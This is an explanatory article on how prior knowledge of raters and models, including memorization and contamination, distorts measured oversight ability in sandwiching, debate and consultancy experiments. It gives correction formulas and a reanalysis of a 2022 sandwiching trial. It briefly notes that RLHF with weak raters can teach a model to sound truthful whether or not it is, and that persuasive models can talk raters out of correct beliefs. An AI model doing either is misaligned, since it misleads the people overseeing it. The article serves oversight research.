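# Prior Knowledge of Raters and Models as a Confound in Human Evaluation

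## Human evaluation as a test of oversight

In human evaluation, people judge an AI system's output by marking it right or wrong, scoring it, or picking the better of two answers. AI companies use these judgements to compare models and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second predicts people will rank highly.

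The *rater* is the person who judges the output. In experiments where models argue a case, the rater is usually called the *judge*, and may also be a model. The *source* is what the rater judges the output against, such as a story, a maths problem or a body of medical fact. *Prior knowledge* is what a rater or a model knew about the source or the answer before the evaluation began. For example, a rater may have already read the story. A model may have been trained on the story along with the questions and their answers, which researchers call *contamination*. *Memorization* is a model's ability to reproduce or use a particular training text without being given it.

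Prior knowledge distorts results most when a study uses ratings to measure the raters themselves. Safety researchers want to know whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. To find out, they show people a model's answers and count how often they tell the good ones from the bad. They treat the result as a measure of *oversight ability*, which is how well a rater can tell right output from wrong on questions the rater could not have settled alone. If the rater could have settled them alone, the score does not measure that ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in experiments where a judge listens to two models argue. Unless the experimenters know what the judge believed beforehand, a correct verdict may reflect the argument or "simply pre-existing knowledge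 of the correct answer". Prior knowledge is therefore a confound, a factor that affects the score but is not what the study is meant to measure.

### Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors

The research field that studies this kind of supervision is *scalable oversight*, a term whose meaning has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 paper on oversight of AI-run research, gives two definitions. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues used it for the supervision of "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A rater who already knows the material is useful if the problem is a shortage of human hours, but is no longer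 an example of the problem if the shortage is of human competence.

*Comprehension Audits* also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. Almost everything known about them comes from experiments, so judging them depends heavily on reading the experimental scores correctly.

If a model outperforms everyone at a task, nobody can judge whether supervising it worked. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes a way around this called *sandwiching*. The researcher picks a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group supervises the model, and the stronger group grades the result. In one example, people who cannot program try to get a coding model to work as well as it does under expert software engineers. In another, people who barely know French supervise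 a model that translates between French and English. Cotra wanted researchers to start practicing early because people will eventually need to supervise models that beat nearly everyone at nearly everything.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with strict roles. The non-experts may use the model however they like, but they get no help from the experts and cannot use anything the experts have already written. The experts only grade the results at the end. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues relaxed this requirement and used existing answer keys instead of expert graders. Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a 2026 study of software requirements, the non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software but could not check the finished code. The model drafts a requirements document, which is much easier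 to assess.

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, has two equally capable models argue against each other before a weaker judge. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which each debater defends one of two answers. Both see the earlier rounds and write their next arguments at the same time. After three rounds, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

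*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced *consultancy* as a comparison for debate. A judge questions a single expert, who argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half, and then decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a 2026 paper on when people can verify a model's answer, points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position. However, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, whereas a chatbot user who does the same is right as often as the chatbot. The *deference baseline* is the accuracy of a rater who accepts whatever the model says, and it can be high with a good model.

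### Two question sets: QuALITY and MMLU

Many of these experiments draw their questions from one of two collections, which differ in what a rater could know in advance.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a reading test with 6,737 four-option questions about 381 English texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Of the texts, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of those are science fiction. The rest are articles from *Slate* magazine and other non-fiction. Freelance writers read each text in full before writing questions on it. Two groups of readers then tested every question. One group had unlimited time, while the other had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. The HARD subset contains the 3,360 questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong.

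A typical QuALITY question asks for a character's greatest fear and offers disappointment, madness, being lost and alone, or living forever. Anyone who has read the story can answer, but other people can only guess. The *no-source baseline* is the accuracy of a rater or model given only the question and the possible answers. The *ceiling* is the accuracy of a rater with full access to the source. On a sample of 20 texts, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each question. The majority answer was right 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on HARD questions.

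*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In one question, a patient has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must identify which blood vessel the surgeon damaged. Crowdworkers without special training got 34.5% right, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get 89.8% right, using top examination candidates' scores where they existed and educated guesses where they didn't.

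Experimenters create non-experts differently with the two sets. With QuALITY, they can make almost any adult a non-expert by hiding the story or allowing too little time to read it. MMLU has no single text to hide, so they have to find people who don't know the answers. This is difficult because people's knowledge is uneven, and someone who knows very little law may have worked as a nurse. MMLU was also an odd choice for this purpose because Hendrycks and colleagues built it to measure what models had learned in training. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice exams for medical licensing, and developers train models on text from the same web.

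Human raters are less likely than models to already know the stories in QuALITY. Pang and colleagues criticized an earlier reading test because most of its books and films were famous, so training data contained plenty of discussion of them. QuALITY's old magazine science fiction is more obscure, but it is also free to download. Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4, the model they used, had trained on their stories. They warned that this could spoil a later experiment with a model as judge, though it did no harm when GPT-4 was a debater, because debaters get the full text anyway.

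### Who already knows the source

Prior knowledge can lie with the rater, with the model, with both or with neither, and each case invites a different mistake.

| Who already knows the source | Everyday example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A tenant pastes in a lease that the landlord wrote yesterday and asks a chatbot to explain it. | The tenant accepts a confident misreading. |
| Only the rater | A retired driver asks about her town's bus routes in 1985, which no website describes. | She spots false answers from memory, and an observer credits her with skill at checking. |
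| Only the model | A student asks for an essay on a Victorian novel he has never opened, though the web is full of notes on it. | He takes recalled criticism for fresh analysis, or agrees with all of it, turns out to be right, and appears to have judged well. |
| Both | A film fan asks about the plot of *Casablanca*. | Nearly every verdict is right although the fan checked nothing. A misquotation familiar to both, such as "Play it again, Sam", slips through. |

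A study of oversight is meant to count mistakes like the tenant's. In the other rows, something besides checking helped produce the verdict.

Sandwiching and debate deliberately use models that know more than the rater, because they imitate situations where people oversee such models. This knowledge gap becomes a problem when the model is right so often that raters can score well just by agreeing with it. Consultancy avoids this by making the consultant right exactly half the time, but this makes it less like ordinary use.

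A single study usually mixes several of these cases, since a rater may know the answer to one question but not the next. Raters may also hold false beliefs, which can lower a score just as true ones can raise it. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited some judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and some who doubted it, and debate helped the first group more.

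### Establishing the truth and measuring oversight

However, ratings are often meant to establish whether an output is good, and raters who know the source material are better qualified to judge that. *GDPval*, a 2025 benchmark of professional work, has people from the relevant occupation compare pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. A comparison takes over an hour on average, and even so, two experts agree only 71% of the time. Hiring people who knew less would not improve those ratings. Raters' knowledge also matters in training because, as Michael and colleagues point out, if the raters in RLHF cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

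Knowledge or skill that would make someone an excellent rater in a study meant to find correct answers disqualifies them from a study meant to measure oversight. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks, and in each group one person did far better than the rest without any help from the model. The top person scored 84% against 57% for the rest on MMLU questions, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY questions under a time limit. Bowman and colleagues left both people out of the results. One seemed to be unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, whereas a sandwiching experiment assumes that its non-experts lack something the model can supply.

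A well-built sandwiching experiment needs both expert and non-expert raters and keeps their roles separate. The experts, or an answer key, establish the correct answers, and the non-experts are the people being tested. Confusion arises when researchers use one set of ratings for both purposes. Suppose a hospital asks its doctors to grade a chatbot's medical answers, and the doctors catch nearly every error. Their grades are good evidence about the chatbot but no evidence that patients would have caught the errors, or that the doctors would catch errors in a field where the chatbot knows more than they do.

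### Why the score sheet does not show it

In Bowman and colleagues' MMLU experiment, participants chose one of four answers and marked their confidence on a five-point scale. A participant who correctly chose B with 80% confidence may have questioned the model from several angles, found a contradiction in its answers and worked out the truth. She may instead have learned the fact at school, or had no idea and accepted the model's answer. The recorded data would be the same in all three cases, but only the first involves any checking. The confidence rating doesn't help distinguish them, because a person can be as sure of something she remembers as of something she has verified.

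Conversations can provide more evidence than scores. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the 2022 MMLU data to see how long each participant had talked to the model. The pattern led them to suspect that participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not, which the published accuracy figures gave no sign of. A team that works this way can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, without anyone examining an argument.

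Experimenters can also find out what judges knew before the model said anything. Michael and colleagues asked each judge for a probability at the start, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%, roughly what one would hope for from people who have never seen the story. Carro and colleagues also ask first, and they arrange for about half the judges to start with the correct general belief and half with the incorrect one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Goodman, Shah and their co-authors had judges answer some questions with no help from another model. Khan and colleagues gave a "naive" judge only the question and the two answers, partly to detect contamination when the judge was itself a model.

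That check matters because a judge that knows as much as the debaters does not need them. Khan and colleagues note that such a judge can ignore the transcript and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy may then be high, but it would be the same if the debaters had written nonsense.

A no-source baseline measures how often a group of raters is right without help, but it cannot show which of their later correct verdicts came from memory. It also misses knowledge that raters recall only later. A judge who cannot answer the question at first may recognise the story when a debater quotes a line from it.

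## How prior knowledge changes a measured score

Suppose a rater judges the answers to 100 questions and already knew 30 of them. She judges 95% of those 30 correctly, since memory sometimes fails, and 65% of the other 70. Her oversight ability is the 65%, but an experimenter who cannot tell which questions she knew sees only her overall score, 74%. If *k* is the share of items that raters already know, then

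> measured accuracy = k × (accuracy on known items) + (1 − k) × (accuracy on unknown items)

If every item is either familiar or unfamiliar to the rater, prior knowledge raises her score by *k* times the difference between her accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar items, where *k* is the share of items that are familiar. If 30% of the items are familiar and she judges 95% of those and 65% of the rest correctly, her score is nine points too high. A false belief can lower the score instead. If she had learned a popular misconception and judged only 30% of the familiar items correctly, she would score 54.5%, which is 10.5 points too low.

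Known items have the opposite effect on measured gains. Researchers usually want to know whether a *protocol*, meaning a set procedure for supervising a model, makes raters more accurate. Suppose the rater would get 50% of the unknown items right without help and gets 65% right with it, a true gain of 15 points. Over all 100 items she scores 63.5% without help and 74% with it, so the measured gain is only 10.5 points:

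> measured gain = (1 − k) × (true gain on unknown items)

Prior knowledge therefore makes raters look better at oversight than they are and makes the protocol look less useful than it is. An experimenter who knows *k* can divide 10.5 by 0.7 to recover the 15-point gain, provided that the protocol leaves accuracy on known items unchanged. If a persuasive model talks the rater out of some correct beliefs, so that her accuracy on known items falls from 95% to 90%, the measured gain drops to 9 points and the division gives about 13. A 10.5-point gain is also harder to detect than a 15-point one, and a study with separate groups of raters would need about 1.8 times as many answers to have the same chance of detecting it.

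### Answering from memory and deferring on the rest

A rater can also score well without checking anything, by using the strategy that Recchia and colleagues suspected in the 2022 MMLU data: answer what she knows and defer on the rest. If she is always right about what she knows and the model's accuracy is *m*, then

> score = k + (1 − k) × m

With *k* at 0.4 and *m* at 0.6, she scores 76% with the model's help. The model alone scores 60%, and on four-option questions she would score 55% alone by guessing when she didn't know the answer. The pair scores well above either one alone, which is what researchers hope to see when oversight works.

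Her gain over the model is *k* × (1 − *m*), because her knowledge only helps where the model is wrong. If *k* is 0.4, she gains 16 points when the model is 60% accurate but only 2 points when it is 95% accurate. A large gain with a weak model is therefore no reason to expect a large gain with a strong one.

Small gains also take many questions to detect. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) planned their study around earlier results in which a model scored 87.7% and a combination of people and model scored 89.3%. They estimated that they would need 250 questions to distinguish people's scores from the model's, but 1,500 to distinguish the combination's score from the model's.

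The formula also assumes independence, meaning that the model is right equally often on the items the rater knows and on those she doesn't. This is unlikely, since facts that many people know also tend to appear often in training data. Without independence, the gain is *k* times the difference between the rater's accuracy and the model's accuracy on the items she answers herself. If the model gets 90% of those right while still averaging 60% overall, her gain is 4 points instead of 16. If she overrates her knowledge and is less accurate than the model on those items, answering them herself lowers the score.

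In Xu and colleagues' data, human and model errors were far from independent. More than 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini answered questions from a range of existing tests. On the 952 questions used for the comparison, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. If their errors were independent, the people would have been right and the model wrong on 15.5% of questions, but this happened on only 8.9%. Part of the gap arises because some tests were hard for everyone, but calculating the expected rate separately within each test still gives 12%. The best method for choosing between the human and model answers was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone.

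### The deference baseline

The same formula appears in research on testing job candidates. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a candidate's score comes from the AI assistant. They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this kind. In their model, a candidate either can do the human part of a task or submits the AI's output unchanged, so the AI's success rate on its own sets a floor for everyone's score.

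A task with a higher floor provides less information about the person. Peh and colleagues calculate the loss for a task where the candidate has a 50% chance of being able to do the human part. With a floor of *c*, the task keeps (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*) of its statistical information, which determines how precisely a test can estimate ability. With a floor of 0.5, a third of the information remains, so an examiner needs three times as many tasks for the same precision. By the same formula, a floor of 0.95 requires 39 times as many. Peh and colleagues acknowledge that real candidates don't fit this model exactly, because they mix strategies, edit the AI's work a little, and sometimes fail at things they could have done.

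In an oversight experiment, the floor is the deference baseline, which is the accuracy a judge would get by always believing the model. When the model chooses its own answers, this baseline equals the model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) illustrate its importance with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. They argue that OpenTrust would produce more accurate verdicts than any real protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong model, because current models usually give true answers. In a quick trial on school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

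Comparing raters' accuracy with what they would score by always believing the model can reverse the conclusion of a study. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people judged GPT-4's answers to hard two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, spending about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the two groups of raters averaged 73% and 74%. The raters beat a coin toss by more than 20 points but did no better than if they had simply believed GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues recommend that any test of a protocol include the comparison with believing the model.

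A lazy rater may be able to score higher than she would by accepting the model's first answer. Peh and colleagues had a model attempt their test tasks using several methods that take a candidate almost no effort, such as pasting in the whole task, pasting it in pieces, or passing on each new message as it arrived. Pasting in the whole task failed on ten of the 16 tasks, but only three of those ten also resisted all the other methods. Similarly, a rater in an oversight study could score above *m* without checking anything, by asking the model the same question five times and taking the majority answer.

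### Errors caught and false alarms

Memorization raises the deference baseline. A model that has memorized a source makes fewer mistakes about it, so a rater who accepts everything looks more accurate. Suppose raters mark each output right or wrong. Let *h* be the share of wrong outputs that they reject, and *f* the share of right outputs that they reject by mistake. Then

> accuracy = m × (1 − f) + (1 − m) × h

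A rater who accepts everything has *h* and *f* equal to zero, so her accuracy equals *m*. The table compares her with a careful rater who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 15% of correct answers.

| Rater | New source (model 60% right) | Memorized source (model 95% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60% | 95% |
| Checks carefully | 79% | 84% |

The careful rater is 19 points ahead on the new source and 11 points behind on the memorized one, although neither rater has changed. If a study reports only accuracy, readers may conclude that the rater who never catches an error is the better overseer. The table is based on the assumption that the careful rater catches the same share of errors in both cases, but a strong model's few remaining errors may be harder to spot.

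Experimenters can avoid this by reporting *h* and *f* separately. The two rates come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. *Beyond detection rate*, an article on sustained attention, explains that a person looking for a faint signal can detect it (a hit), overlook it (a miss), report one that isn't there (a false alarm) or correctly report nothing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that review recommendations, where rejecting a flawed recommendation is a hit and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm.

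The theory combines the two rates into two other numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the rater tells wrong outputs from right ones. The *criterion* measures how readily she rejects anything at all:

> d′ = z(h) − z(f)
>
> criterion = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. The careful rater in the table has a d′ of about 1.56 and a criterion of 0.26. A more suspicious rater, who catches 90% of errors but rejects 40% of correct answers, has almost the same d′, 1.53, but a criterion of −0.51. She rejects more answers but is no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Peh and colleagues point out that a test that counts only the errors caught gives suspicious raters higher scores. These formulas assume that the evidence the rater sees follows a bell curve for right outputs and another of equal width for wrong ones.

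*h* is also hard to measure when the model is very accurate. If only five answers in 100 are wrong, each one moves *h* by 20 percentage points, and a rater who catches all five gets an infinite d′. Peh and colleagues use a standard adjustment that adds half a hit and one error to the counts, so five out of five becomes 92%. They also recommend combining results from several tasks. Experimenters can insert errors deliberately, but these may differ from the model's own mistakes.

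Separating results by whether the model was right can show where a gain came from. In one part of their study, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The participants mostly adopted correct suggestions, which is much less useful for oversight than rejecting bad ones.

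Sudhir and colleagues propose replacing judge accuracy with the *agent score difference*. They have a model argue for the true answer and record the probability that the judge gives that answer, then do the same for the false answer. The score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who always believes the model scores zero, however accurate the model usually is.

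None of these measures removes the effect of the rater's prior knowledge. A rater can catch an error because she remembers the right answer, which raises both *h* and d′. A judge who knows the answer and ignores the model also produces a high agent score difference. Sudhir and colleagues therefore compare each protocol with a judge who receives no help. In their small experiment on 100 maths problems, debate scored above this baseline and consultancy below it.

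### Correcting for guessing

A no-source baseline overstates *k* because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Examiners have long had a correction for this. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace it to 1924 and list it among 21 scoring methods for such tests. With *R* right answers, *W* wrong answers and *n* options per question,

> number known = R − W/(n − 1)

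On questions with *n* options, someone who guesses blindly gets about one right for every *n* − 1 wrong, so dividing the number of wrong answers by *n* − 1 estimates how many right answers were luck. A rater with 40 right and 60 wrong on four-option questions knew about 20 of the answers. On two-option questions, a rater with 65 right and 35 wrong knew about 30. The crowdworkers who got 34.5% on MMLU, which has four options per question, would have known roughly 13% of the answers.

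The correction is accurate only if people either know an answer or guess evenly among all the options. Kanzow and colleagues expect most examinees to have partial knowledge. Suppose a rater can rule out two of the four options on every question and guesses between the other two. She gets half of the questions right, and her corrected score implies that she knew a third of the answers, although she was certain of none. Attractive wrong options can make the estimate too low. Peh and colleagues note that people who lack the ability a question tests often do worse than chance, and in that case the correction subtracts too much.

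Guessing also makes learning look smaller. Suppose raters know 20% of the answers before a debate and 50% afterwards, and guess the rest from four options. Their score rises from 40% to 62.5%, so a true gain of 30 points appears as 22.5. In *Guessing and Forgetting*, Cor and Sood (2016) developed a statistical method to correct such before-and-after comparisons, assuming that people do not forget what they know over short periods. When they applied it to Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public answer questions before and after discussing an issue, their estimates of learning rose by about 13%. Cor and Sood point out in *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* that the problem is worse when a test has no "don't know" option, because people then guess at least as often. Many debate experiments do not offer this option.

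### The share of the gap that a protocol closes

A gain of 15 points means more when only 20 points were available than when 50 were. Researchers who train strong models on a weaker model's answers express such gains as a share of the possible improvement. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits this measure, *performance gap recovered*, to Burns and colleagues (2023). For raters, the same idea gives

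> share of gap closed = (assisted accuracy − no-source baseline) / (ceiling − no-source baseline)

If raters score 50% without the source, 65% with the protocol and 90% with the full source, the protocol closes 37.5% of the gap. Items that raters already know can cancel out of this measure. Suppose 30% of the items are known and raters get 95% of those right in all three conditions. The scores become 63.5%, 74% and 91.5%, and the protocol still closes 37.5% of the gap. This works only if the raters in each condition know the same items equally well. A ceiling taken from a different study, with different readers, may not meet that requirement.

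Even when the known items cancel, they shrink the gap, which makes the result less reliable. With 30% known, an error of one point in the assisted score moves the share by about 3.6 points. With 90% known, the gap is four points and the same error moves the share by 25 points. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raises a similar concern about a 500-question maths test, where one question is worth 0.2 points, and repeats the measurement on a larger set.

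The measure doesn't rule out deference either. If the model in this example is 85% accurate, a rater who always accepts its answer closes 87.5% of the gap. A study that reports the share of the gap closed should also report the share that deference alone would close.

### Measuring what raters already knew

To use these corrections, experimenters need to estimate *k* or find a way to make it small. They have four main options.

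| Design | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate no-source group | Estimates average prior knowledge without affecting the assisted raters | Needs more people and does not show what each assisted rater knew |
| Pretest of the same raters | Gives a first answer for each rater and item | Raters commit themselves before they see the model's output |
| Familiarity question | Is quick and requires no answer | People misjudge what they know |
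| Dropping known items or knowledgeable raters | Leaves less prior knowledge in the score | Selects partly on luck and changes the sample |

A separate no-source group, such as the naive judges in debate studies, must resemble the assisted raters, so experimenters should assign people to the two groups at random. Such a group is more useful for estimating *k* than as a baseline for evaluating a protocol. Sudhir and colleagues point out that on a reading test, a debate judge receives more information than a judge who sees only the question. A protocol may therefore beat the baseline simply by passing on some of the text.

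With a pretest, the same person answers before and after receiving help. This is common in research on AI advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it as the judge-advisor system, in which the participant makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. Carro and colleagues also use a pretest when they ask about beliefs before a debate, and Recchia and colleagues asked for a probability before showing GPT-4's answer. A probability is more informative than a choice alone, because a rater who picks the right answer with 52% confidence is probably guessing.

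Giving a first answer, as raters do in a pretest, may change how they treat the advice that follows. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews research in which people often discounted advice that was far from their initial judgment, though clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of AI assistance in radiology, participants who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice found it less useful. If a pretest makes raters stubborn, it lowers the measured benefit of a protocol. Experimenters could check for this by giving the pretest to a random half of the raters and comparing the two halves' final scores.

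A familiarity question ("Have you read this story?") avoids that commitment but relies on self-reports. Peh and colleagues warn that people's beliefs about their skill are not the same as their actual skill. Recchia and colleagues asked raters about their medical, legal and invented-language experience and whether they had native-level English. None of the four significantly predicted the probability that raters assigned to correct answers. Experience may have made little difference on such hard questions, or yes-or-no answers may have been too crude to capture it.

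Dropping the items raters already know can create a false gain. Suppose raters take a pretest of two-option questions, and the experimenter keeps only the questions they got wrong, so their initial accuracy on these is zero. If they know nothing and guess again, they will get about half of them right, and a useless protocol will appear to add 50 percentage points. This is *regression to the mean*. Extreme results are partly luck, so a second measurement tends to be closer to the average. A control group that answers twice without help would show the same rise.

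Dropping knowledgeable raters has the same problem. On a pretest of ten two-option questions, someone who knows 30% of such answers and guesses the rest has about a one-in-four chance of scoring five or less. With that score she would seem to be only guessing, so she would stay in the study and get credit for answers she remembered.

Researchers studying unconscious perception often keep only the participants who seem unaware of a stimulus, then test whether it affected them anyway. Psychologists have argued about this practice. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) simulated 200 participants whose awareness and performance scores had a correlation of 0.28. Performance scores averaged 101 overall and still averaged 64 among participants with awareness scores of zero or below, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of unconscious processing. When both scores are measured in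 standard deviations from their averages, the expected performance score is the awareness score times the correlation. Someone 1.3 standard deviations below average in awareness should therefore be only about 0.36 standard deviations below average in performance.

According to *Progressing, not regressing*, this happens partly because the selected group includes people who were aware but scored low by chance. Self-ratings have the same weakness. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* notes that some trials land in the lowest category only because the rating scale is unreliable. Likewise, raters who say a story is "completely unfamiliar" will include some who have read it. A longer pretest reduces the problem because chance affects each score less.

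Experimenters should also be wary of concluding that raters knew nothing because their scores were not statistically significantly above chance. Shanks describes an analysis of 67 experiments on a visual learning task, none of which had found significant awareness. Together, the experiments showed a small but significant amount. On average, each experiment had only about a 20% chance of detecting it.

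Exclusions also change what a study measures. If experimenters drop familiar items, the remaining ones are likely to be more obscure. The model may also be less accurate on them, so experimenters need to recalculate the deference baseline and the ceiling. Dropping the best unaided raters, as Bowman and colleagues did with two participants, may remove people who are good at reading or reasoning along with people who happen to know the answers. Experimenters can limit these problems by setting the exclusion rule in advance and publishing results with and without the exclusions.

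## Assisted non-experts who already knew some of the answers

In their 2022 sandwiching trial, Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions with help from a chat model. The model, now outdated, answered 57% of MMLU questions correctly, whereas GPT-4o averages 84% on a leaderboard that Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) quote in *ChatBench*. But people who also scored 57% alone reached 75% with the older model's help. They may have learned to catch the model's mistakes, or they may have combined what they already knew with information from the model.

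### The 2022 trial

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the five participants for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. They wrote their own messages to the model and could reset the conversation, which erased its record of earlier answers. Participants had no time limit on MMLU. On QuALITY, they had five minutes per question, although the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and the model had the full text.

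Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which tactics worked, although a real overseer has no answer key. The feedback seems to have made little difference, since assisted accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the task.

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
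| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

For the best-prompting scores, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times per question and answered from the version a second model rated highest. Assisted participants still beat it by about ten points on both tasks. They also became more confident, and on MMLU they became overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

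The human averages leave out the top scorer on each task. These two people scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model's best results. Bowman and colleagues concede that dropping them creates "a real but unavoidable selection effect", because it hides cases where the model does not help. With all five people included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The average gains would have been smaller on both tasks even if both top scorers had reached 100% with the model's help.

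### Applying the answer-or-defer formula

If participants answered the questions they knew and deferred on the rest, the previous section's formula predicts their assisted score. This calculation is only an illustration and does not come from Bowman and colleagues.

On MMLU, correcting the unaided score for guessing among four options gives a *k* of about 0.43. The model was right 57.2% of the time, so the predicted score is

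> 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%

The observed score was 75.4%. On QuALITY, *k* is about 0.31 and the formula gives 72.0%, almost five points below the observed 76.8%.

The close match on MMLU is partly luck. With four people and 100 questions per condition, the gap between the predicted and observed scores has a standard error of roughly 2.5 to 5 points, depending on how similar the participants' answers to each question were. So the gap on QuALITY isn't clear evidence against the strategy. The fit also depends on which figure is used for the model's accuracy. Participants reported that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, so the best-prompting scores may be closer to what they saw. With those scores, the formula predicts 80.4% on MMLU and 77.3% on QuALITY, which is a close match on QuALITY but no longer on MMLU.

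The formula's independence assumption, that the model does equally well on known and unknown questions, matters even more. If the model was right on 75% of the known MMLU questions, with the same overall accuracy, the prediction falls to 67.9%. At 90% it falls to 61.5%. If the model was right on every question the participants knew, they would have added nothing and scored 57.2%. If the participants knew the answers to exactly the questions the model got wrong, they could have scored nearly 100%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes this overlap one of the main factors in a general model of when AI assistance helps, along with the AI's accuracy and how people combine its evidence with their own.

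Even an exact match would not prove that participants used the strategy, because real oversight can produce the same score. Someone who knew none of the answers would also score 75.4% if she corrected 56% of the model's wrong answers and abandoned 10% of its right ones.

Participants' notes describe some checking of the model's answers. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model's facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. This check was stronger because they could compare the model's claims with the source, and it may be why they beat the formula's first prediction. *k* also has a different meaning on QuALITY, where it mostly represents answers that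 people could find in five minutes, because few of them are likely to have known the stories.

Combining several people's answers helps when they make different mistakes. On MMLU, a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy by 8.8 points without the model but only 2.6 with it. On QuALITY, the gain was 1.4 points without the model and 9.2 with it. Assisted participants on MMLU therefore seem to have shared many of their mistakes. This could happen if they accepted the model's wrong answers without checking them, but also if they checked carefully and found the same bad arguments convincing.

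### Shorter conversations and better answers

Recchia and colleagues suspected from the length of the MMLU conversations that participants were answering from their own knowledge or deferring to the model. In 399 conversations, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered wrongly. They were most accurate when they sent none. The difference was larger when Bowman's team repeated the trial with a stronger model (3.61 messages against 5.80), as Recchia and colleagues report in the extended version of their paper. On QuALITY, the averages were almost identical (4.53 and 4.54), and the repeat trial showed no significant difference either.

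Recchia and colleagues argue that the strategy would not have been useful on QuALITY because participants could not read the whole story. This is slightly overstated, since people working alone under the same time limit got nearly half of the questions right. Participants could have given the answers they found and deferred on the rest.

Question difficulty could also explain the MMLU pattern, and more simply. Hard questions take longer to discuss, and people get more of them wrong whatever strategy they use. A careful checker would probably send more messages and make more mistakes on an obscure point of property law than on basic geography. The QuALITY result does not rule this out, because the time limit may have cut conversations short on the hard questions.

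Participants also sent more than four messages on average even when they were right, whereas someone who simply defers to the model needs to ask only once. Many of them must therefore have questioned the model further, although they may have accepted its answer in the end.

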